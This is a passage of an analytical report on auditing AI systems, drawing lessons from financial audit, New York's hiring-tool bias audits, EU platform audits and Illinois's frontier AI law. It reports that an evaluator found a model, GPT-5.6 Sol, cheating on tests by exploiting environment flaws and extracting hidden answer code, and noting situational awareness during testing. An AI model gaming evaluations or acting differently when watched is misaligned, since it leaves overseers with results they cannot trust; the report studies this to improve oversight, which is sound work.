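Tarn's auditor judges the accounts against rules that Tarn did not write and that other companies also follow. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) tried to develop similar rules for AI audits. They were all affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, and they modelled their method on financial audit. They require criteria specific enough for an auditor to form "an unambiguous opinion" on each one. They wrote 14 criteria for hiring software: eight on the statistical analysis of bias, three on who in the company is responsible for it, and three on the company's assessment of the risks.

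People can agree beforehand on how to measure whether a hiring tool treats applicants equally, because the tool has a single purpose. General-purpose models don't, and Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most advanced systems. Governments are still working out basic evaluation practices. In February 2026, a ten-member network of government bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and the European Union, published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary.

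METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the evaluation criteria. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and it calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

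| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tests. It is as if Tarn's profit could be £10 million or £240 million depending on how the accountant treated one kind of invoice.

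METR has a standard rule, and another evaluator who applied it to the same data would probably also get about 11 hours. But a rule that gives consistent results may still measure the wrong thing. A customer who wants a model to write software has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as success, because attackers also need to find and exploit hidden flaws. Running the same tests again would not settle who is right. METR's tests also become less informative for very capable models, because only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

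Because its own test had not produced a usable answer, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but a financial auditor would be uncomfortable relying on the auditee's figures for that reason.

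### Materiality

Tarn's auditor could set materiality at £500,000 because errors in accounts are sums of money, which he can add up and compare with the company's profit. A monetary threshold doesn't work for the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a faulty safeguard adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million a year, which might be immaterial to a company with billions in revenue, but people who could die in the accident would still want to know about the fault. In practice, nobody could estimate such a small probability with any confidence.

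Auditors could instead treat an error as material if correcting it might change an important decision. They already do something similar when they set a lower materiality threshold for payments to directors. If a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 on a certain test, an error of two points is immaterial when the reported score is 30 but material when it is 59. Materiality can therefore be adapted to AI audits where the developer has set measurable thresholds, but not where the threshold is something like "could cause serious harm", because the auditor can't tell how close the model is to it.

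### Risk and internal controls

An AI auditor can begin with what a model could do without safeguards, much as Tarn's auditor began with inherent risk. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, apparently one without the usual restrictions. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing such versions to find the worst case. If a model cannot perform a dangerous task even without restrictions, the auditor has less need to test the safeguards against that task.

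Safeguards are only loosely comparable to internal controls. Tarn's signed delivery notes help keep its accounts accurate. A filter that blocks dangerous requests doesn't make a system card more accurate, and is more like the lock on Tarn's warehouse. A closer counterpart to the delivery note would be a rule that a second employee check every test result before the company publishes it. An AI auditor has to examine both kinds of control, because a company could have weak filters and report them honestly, or strong filters and publish careless figures.

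Both kinds of control can leave records, so the methods for testing controls carry over almost unchanged. If a filter flagged 50,000 conversations a year and staff had to review each one within a day, an auditor who found no failures in a random sample of 59 would learn as much about this control as Tarn's auditor learned about the delivery notes. He would need an expert to judge whether the reviewers made good decisions, and a separate test for dangerous conversations that the filter missed, since those are not among the 50,000.

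Treating the parts of audit risk as independent is even less safe for AI than it was at Tarn. A more capable model can do more harm without safeguards and may also be better at evading them, so inherent risk and control risk can rise together.

AI auditors disagree about who should run the tests. Lam and colleagues contrast "direct assessment", in which the auditor tests the system, with "indirect verification", in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. They chose indirect verification for their own method, partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work, but they accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Financial auditors use both, and always test some of the figures themselves. Combining the two seems the better approach for AI. METR published all three of its estimates for Sol, but a company could report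 only the estimate that suited it, and an auditor who saw only the company's file might not know about the others.

### Sampling

The calculation for Tarn's delivery notes works for much lower failure rates, but the samples become very large. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million trials, the auditor needs enough trials (*n*) without a failure to satisfy:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

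Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million trials would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure. This may be affordable for short questions that software can mark. At one cent each, the trials would cost $30,000. If each trial is a long task that costs $10 to run, they would cost $30 million. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product. If customers sent it 100 million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

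A more serious obstacle is that the auditor has no suitable population to sample. Tarn's deliveries for the year had already happened, and each had the same chance of selection. An auditor of an AI model wants to know about future requests, and people who intend to misuse a model do not choose theirs at random. Suppose that an odd phrase disables a model's safeguards and appears in one of every billion ordinary requests. Three million random trials would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. But someone who discovers the phrase can use it to bypass the safeguards every time and can tell others about it.

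The trials must also be independent. If an auditor has software reword each of 100 questions 30,000 times, the result is 3 million trials, but a model that handles one version of a question correctly will probably handle most of the other versions correctly too. The 3 million trials may therefore provide little more evidence than the original 100 questions.

Sampling therefore remains useful for checking company records and for finding common mistakes in ordinary use, where the auditor can draw from real requests. It cannot show that a model is safe from deliberate misuse, and is usually impractical for very rare failures.

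### Changes after the audit

Tarn's accounts cover a past year, and the stock it held on the last day of that year does not change after the auditor signs. Readers of an AI audit mostly want to know about the model they will be using next month. By then the company may have given the model new standing instructions, connected it to another tool or relaxed a filter. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift", and any of them could make the audit's conclusion misleading even if the underlying model is the same.

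Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should state the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as the company's governance, once or twice a year. They would review releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any time. However, auditors have no agreed threshold for which changes should cancel a conclusion. If every small change did, a conclusion would rarely be valid for long, but if too few did, readers could be relying on an audit of a product that had since changed substantially.

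A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness" when it evaluated Sol.

### The opinion

The report is the easiest part of a financial audit to imitate. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the structure of their report from accounting. Their assessor interviews people ranging from executives to those whom the system affects. He then grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading" and reaches one of four conclusions:

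- He did not have enough access to judge.
- The system falls short of basic industry expectations.
- It meets basic expectations but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- It meets best practice.

The conclusion "insufficient access" closely matches a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion. The other three conclusions go further than an opinion on accounts, because they rate how well the company did its work.

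Kim and colleagues tried the method on a private firm's tool for sorting documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews found problems. For example, a designer of the document tool, which the firm had abandoned, described it as something "no one was asking for". But the researchers did not collect data on how well either tool performed, so they tested only the part of the method that examines how people built the system. They also interviewed six experts, who were mostly positive, although one thought the method less applicable to general-purpose AI and another could not imagine companies agreeing to it. The accountancy firm PwC sponsored a research centre that helped fund the work.

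Publishing the opinion is also harder in AI at present. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post about Sol. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the post's conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A financial audit would likewise give readers little assurance if the client could veto the auditor's opinion.

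### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of assurance AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates for the levels as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What he could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, through a software interface, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and real practice; any deliberate concealment |
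| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas he did not sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
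| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering and checks on the computer hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks he found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles limited assurance in finance, and some professions would not call it an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

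Level 2 is closest to Tarn's audit. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model he examined is the one customers use. He could then report that he had reproduced the company's results and that it had followed its own release procedure. He still assumes the company is not actively deceiving him. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected this level to be achievable by mid-year, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect company secrets.

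At level 3, the auditor can examine anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. They might confirm that it has not secretly trained any model above an agreed size. At level 4, the auditor assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would make unannounced inspections, pay rewards to whistleblowers, and take apart sample computer chips to look for tampering.

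Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors cannot be sure they have seen everything. An employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment, or take a copy of a model out on a USB stick, and it is very difficult to prove that nobody has. Auditors would also need the information the company most wants to protect. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else, but the methods are still too slow for the largest models. Confidential joint testing has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use. Even if auditors solved both problems once, they would have to keep their knowledge current as the company changed its systems.

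They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They also mention a simpler step, placing auditors inside the company with an employee's access, which Anthropic has since done with METR. These auditors see far more than someone who tests a model from outside, but they can still be deceived, as employees can.

Financial audit offers nothing like level 4, and Brundage and colleagues themselves say that it has a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. At the top levels, they are therefore asking AI auditors to do something financial auditors have not managed.

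They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A legislature would have to decide how much scrutiny justifies the burden. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most advanced models to evaluate the risks they pose to society at large. Under EU law, any such requirement must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that regulators have no established method for deciding when an evaluation meets this test. Tarn's auditor could calculate his sample size from a target risk of 5 per cent, but nobody has agreed on a comparable target for AI.

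### Penetration testing and safety engineering

Penetration testing is another possible model, besides financial audit. A company hires experts to break into its computer systems as a real attacker would. The experts search for a single weakness that lets them in, or combine several small ones, instead of drawing cases at random. They might, for example, find an odd phrase that 3 million random trials would probably miss. This makes their methods much better suited than sampling to testing safeguards against misuse.

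A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does, because a foreign government with more time and money might succeed where a small team of testers gave up. Testers should therefore report their skill level, how long they tried and what access they had, without converting a failed attack into a percentage of confidence. Companies could also make the test easier to pass by hiring weak testers. Brundage and colleagues want such testing to be central to any audit that covers security or misuse.

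Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power study how equipment, staff and management work together, because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the Chernobyl disaster on flaws in the reactor's design and also on the errors of the people who ran it. To show that a system is safe enough, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. A developer might argue that criminals cannot use its model for a serious cyberattack, for these reasons:

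1. The filters block nearly all dangerous requests.
2. Staff identify and ban users who get past the filters before they can complete an attack.
3. Nobody can steal the model and run it without filters.
4. The filters have not changed since the company tested them.

The whole argument of this safety case depends on preventing theft of the model, because the filters and the staff no longer matter if thieves can copy it. A list of test scores would not show that dependence. The weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it and may leave out a hazard that nobody there has imagined. Aviation engineers learned about many hazards from decades of accidents and near misses, and AI developers have much less experience to draw on.

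An AI audit could use all three methods. Penetration testers could attack the filters and try to steal the model. An auditor trained in finance could sample the records of banned users and check when the company last changed its filters. Safety engineers could judge whether the four reasons, if true, are enough to support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose something like this, with a level 2 auditor who checks most or all of the company's safety case.

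### What an auditor could sign today

Financial audit methods suit claims about what a company has done, because those actions left records. They are much less useful for claims about what a model might do.

| Claim | Can an auditor support it? |
|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it reports before release, on the version it released. | Yes, in much the same way as he audits accounts. |
| Staff followed the company's written safety procedures last year. | Yes, by sampling records and interviewing staff, if the procedures are specific enough. |
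| The model achieved a certain score on a named test on a certain date. | Yes, if he can repeat the test and the scoring rules are clear. |
| A skilled team failed to break the safeguards in 300 hours. | Yes, as a statement about that attempt. |
| The model cannot carry out a certain dangerous task. | Not yet, because better methods might get more out of it. |
| The safeguards fail less than once in a million attempts at misuse. | No, because misusers do not choose their requests at random. |
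| The risk of a catastrophe is low and will remain so. | Not yet. Experts can give an opinion, but not with the assurance of a financial audit. |

METR now proposes to examine AI companies as well as their models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether AI systems working inside the company could do serious harm unnoticed. An auditor can check that the list of incidents matches the company's records, but can only predict whether staff would notice a new kind of harm. METR accepts no payment for this work, so it has no fee to lose, but it often needs the companies' cooperation. It carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its list in partnership with a developer.

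An audit limited to the claims that financial methods can support would still be valuable, since outsiders have to take most of those claims on trust. But it would create a wide expectation gap, because many people would take a clean opinion on a company's procedures to mean that its models were safe. It could also influence the company's own checks, since the company would get no more credit for an engineer's unrecorded investigation of a strange test result than Tarn got for its storekeeper's judgement.

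## Audits already required of hiring tools and online platforms

Two laws already require outside audits of systems that rely on AI, although neither is aimed at frontier developers. New York City has enforced its law on employers' hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's law covers the largest online platforms, whose auditors have now reported three times. Auditors under both laws started with few agreed criteria, as auditors of AI developers would.

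### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, he uses the share who score above the median. He then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. Suppose that a tool puts forward 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women. Their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.35, so the women's impact ratio is:

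0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might lose a discrimination suit. The auditor doesn't have to conclude whether the tool meets a standard, so the "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit as the IAASB uses the word. In Illinois, by contrast, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

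Employers decide whether the New York law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that its tool is exempt without telling the city.

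### Why so few employers published an audit

About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues later checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, less than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and software vendors. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software scores or sorts people.

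An employer with no published audit may use no automated hiring tool, or may use one that genuinely falls outside the rules. It may have told recruiters to give the tool's score less weight so that the rules no longer apply, which is creative compliance. Or it may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these four cases apart, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. None of the four is a compliance ritual, because a ritual requires someone to carry out the check.

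The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how well the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints. A statement from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Candidates who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss the employers who disclose the least.

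The 17 cases suggest that some of the silence was plain non-compliance, though they do not show how much. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

Employers who expected a bad result also had a reason not to publish it. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, while a published impact ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected candidate's lawyer. This may partly explain why the published figures look good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 reports, and 96 per cent were above 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish, these figures are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

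### What the published bias audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues split the 44 reports into 116 audits, one for each tool and type of job. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of ratios were at least 0.8. The two findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues' 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the 4 per cent below 0.8 comes to roughly one per report.

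Most audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, since many people leave those questions blank. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* people out of *n* in a group were selected, and *x* more applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, suppose that 50 more applicants did not state their sex and that all of them were women. The tool would then have selected between 35 and 85 of 150 women, depending on how many of the 50 it selected, and their impact ratio could be anything from 0.47 to 1.13. On the same assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in real audits that disclosed the number of missing answers could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants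 resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The law also lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analysis. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use invented test data, as 16 per cent of the reports did. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they could not show anything about how the tool treats real people.

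Groves and colleagues (2024) asked auditors about their work. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, auditors had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law let dishonest firms pick favourable figures. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating impact ratios. This was the main reason that 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, although the definition of an impact ratio rules this out.

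An audit of random scores is the closest thing to a compliance ritual in this record, but such audits were rare, and the rest should not be described that way. An employer that has real data analysed and publishes the results has met the legal minimum, even if it does nothing else, and candidates get the information the city council chose to give them. The published summaries do not record whether anyone inside the company acted on a low ratio.

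A second year of audits might have shown whether ratios improved, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the follow-ups reused data from the same period as the earlier report, and many gave no information on whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio could reflect a better tool or a different set of applicants. Some employers had also replaced the old report with the new one, so the first was no longer publicly available.

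### Europe's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies much more demanding rules to far fewer companies. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must be audited every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit. Under the European Commission's draft rules, auditors were also to consider inherent, control and detection risk, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024).

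The auditor gives an opinion on each duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform publishes a response. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY (Ernst & Young), Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024.

### Criteria borrowed from the auditee

Some of the DSA's duties are easy to check, such as keeping documents for three years. Others are vague, such as the duties to act "without undue delay" and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or public health, and in 2024 nobody had settled what that involved.

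*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY, in its audit of Facebook, repeated the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. For example, Facebook defined a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and treated people as frequent offenders after seven infringements in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not interpret the law.

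Holznagel objects that auditors ended up checking whether each platform complied with its own reading of the law. For example, platforms are legally required to offer recommendations without profiling, and campaigners complained that this option did not stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. EY raised no problem with the option, which Holznagel attributes to EY's failure to work out what a real choice would require. The Commission's rules partly encouraged this approach by requiring auditors to draw on information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. One benefit was that outsiders learned for the first time what some of those benchmarks were.

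Most auditors checked whether platforms had followed a procedure for handling systemic risks. Platforms must, for example, assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it. Albert (2025), who read all 19 reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised clearer policies on when to do so, but did not judge whether any particular launch had needed an assessment. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of systemic risk.

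These auditors had a reasonable excuse in the first year, because their opinions would have been hard to compare if each had invented its own standard for "systemic risk". But the consulting firm FTI, which audited X (formerly Twitter), showed that an auditor could do more. It measured the readability of X's terms and conditions with standard tests. It also examined X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and criticised X for treating this purely as a safeguard when it might also create risks.

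### Three rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. In 2024, 72 per cent of opinions on individual duties were positive, 17 per cent positive with comments and 11 per cent negative. In 2025 the shares were 79, 15 and 6 per cent. Overall opinions looked much harsher, because a platform can pass on most duties and still fail as a whole. Of the 23 platforms audited in 2025, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

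In 2025, platforms struggled most with the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43 per cent of platforms a negative opinion on this duty. The failure is specific, checkable and affects ordinary users, so an audit that finds it is more than a formality.

The improvement between the rounds is less certain than it looks, partly because four platforms were new in 2025. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, also reports three shares that add up to 100 per cent, so it seems to have left out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If it did, an auditor can raise the average positive share by withholding an opinion. For example, if an auditor gave 72 positive opinions, 17 with comments and 11 negative, and the next year declined to judge 5 of the 11 failures, the positive share would rise from 72 to 76 per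 cent (72 ÷ 95) although the platform had changed nothing.

In 2024, the auditor FTI gave X negative opinions on parts of its risk duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG records no negative opinion on any of X's individual duties in 2025, but BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

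Wikipedia moved in the opposite direction, from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, and according to Albert's count it kept the same auditor. Its compliance may have worsened, or the auditor may have become stricter. The counting method also exaggerates the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article.

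The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed those available on 1 December. Many auditors again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors, among other duties, and Deloitte left out seven risks at the online shop Shein. FTI was more critical, rating the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. Several platforms had changed how they score risks, which makes their reports harder to compare with earlier ones.

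### Where auditors and the Commission disagree

The Commission enforces the DSA itself and has often concentrated on the duties that auditors would not judge.

| Platform | Auditors on the risk duties | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X | Negative on some duties in 2024, then no conclusion from a new auditor in 2025 | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 over transparency. Its case on the risk duties was still open. |
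| AliExpress | No conclusion on the main duties in 2024. In 2026 a new auditor said it had not shown that its safeguards worked. | Fined it €550 million in July 2026 for poor risk assessment and safeguards |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Fined it €200 million in May 2026 over its 2024 risk assessment |
| TikTok | No conclusion on the main duties in 2024, and again on several duties in 2026 | Reached preliminary findings against it |

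Auditors say they give no opinion on duties the Commission is investigating because it may hold evidence they have not seen. Financial auditors also disclaim an opinion when they lack evidence. But EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor leave out a duty because a regulator is investigating it. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Readers therefore learn least from an audit about the duties the Commission already suspects a platform of breaching.

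For the Temu case, the Commission also had an independent organisation buy products as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the phone chargers tested failed basic safety standards, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. The Commission's tests at AliExpress showed that many illegal products stayed on sale for weeks after the company had detected them. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* adds that the company had judged its own safeguards by a single figure that did not measure whether they kept illegal goods off the site. An auditor could also have made test purchases, and is legally entitled to platform data that an ordinary customer does not have.

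The comparison favours auditors in some respects. They look at every duty each year, whereas the Commission takes years over a case and can investigate only some platforms. FTI criticised X before the Commission had made any decision on the same duties. X seemed to gain from changing its auditor, but AliExpress also changed after the first round and by 2026 was audited by FTI, one of the strictest auditors.

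### Effects on companies' own checks

The evidence fits more than one of the four effects that a mandate can have on self-regulation.

| Effect | New York employers | European platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Possible where a low ratio led an employer or vendor to correct a tool, but the published summaries do not say | Some signs. Platforms set up formal procedures for assessing risk, and negative opinions on the transparency of recommendations disappeared in 2025. |
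| Unchanged | Likely at many of the employers that published nothing | Fits the risk assessments on elections, which hardly changed in substance |
| Hollowed out | Audits on random data look like ritual, but nobody knows whether better checks came before them | Possible where the paperwork improved and the analysis did not |
| Replaced | No evidence | Little evidence. Auditors often adopted the platforms' standards instead of bringing their own. |

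*From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, compares the risk reports that platforms published in 2024 and 2025. It finds no "substantive evolution" in how they handled risks to elections and public debate, while KPMG reports that their general frameworks for assessing risk had matured. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns what the assessments conclude and the second concerns how platforms organise them. A platform that improves its procedure but reaches the same thin conclusions may be treating the assessment as a formality, or it may sincerely believe that the risks are small.

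According to KPMG's account of the audit methods, auditors of the online retailer Zalando often found controls in place but never considered them sufficient to support an opinion, so they tested the results directly, at least in part. Auditors elsewhere did the same for the staff who oversee compliance, because the governance controls they wanted to rely on were missing. These platforms did not yet have self-regulation that an auditor could rely on, but this does not show that audits had damaged it.

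Fines may have had more influence than audits on how Temu checks itself. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan for a risk analysis specific to its platform, with "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. Temu has so far only promised this, under threat, and Short and Toffel's findings on American factories are a reason to wait and see whether it follows through.

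### The missing baseline

In New York, no one recorded how many employers tested their hiring tools for bias before July 2023, or what they did with the results. Once the law required tests only for sex and race, some employers may have stopped broader testing, such as for age or disability, while others may have tested for the first time. An employer's published impact ratio doesn't show which of these it did.

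Europe has a partial baseline from before the audits, but outsiders mostly cannot see it. Platforms completed their first risk assessments in 2023, a year before the first audits, but according to Tremau's *DSA Database*, they did not have to publish them. The Commission refused a request for one large social media platform's 2023 report, and the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in the case. Even a full set of these reports would be an imperfect baseline, because the same law introduced both the risk assessments and the audits, and platforms wrote the first reports knowing that an auditor would read the next ones.

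To study the effect of audits, researchers could send the same test reports of illegal content to platforms just above and just below 45 million users and compare how quickly and accurately they respond. Both groups must answer people who report illegal content, but only platforms above the threshold need an audit. Few platforms are close to the threshold, however. The Commission also supervises the larger ones directly, so a difference between the two groups would show the combined effect of the auditor and the regulator.

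## Frontier AI developers and audits against their own safety policies

The first legal duty for frontier developers to undergo an audit takes effect in Illinois in January 2028, so researchers still have time to record how these companies check themselves beforehand, which nobody did for New York's employers. Until then, any effect of the new laws comes from companies preparing for audits they expect. That effect would probably appear first in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does about them. Developers write these policies themselves, and auditors will soon judge the developers partly against them.

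### The law in December 2026

Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Cooley, the audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the Act applies from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

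The Act requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own policy also breaks the law. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including this requirement to follow its framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

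Some lawyers describe this audit in a way that could mislead their clients. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls them compliance audits. The second description is better because the auditor must decide whether the company followed the rules, which doesn't require deciding whether its models are safe.

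The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. For example, an earlier text of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, required a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. One company could have promised tests by three outside teams before every release, and another could have promised to consult an expert where appropriate. Both would have covered the subject, but only the first would have given an auditor much to check.

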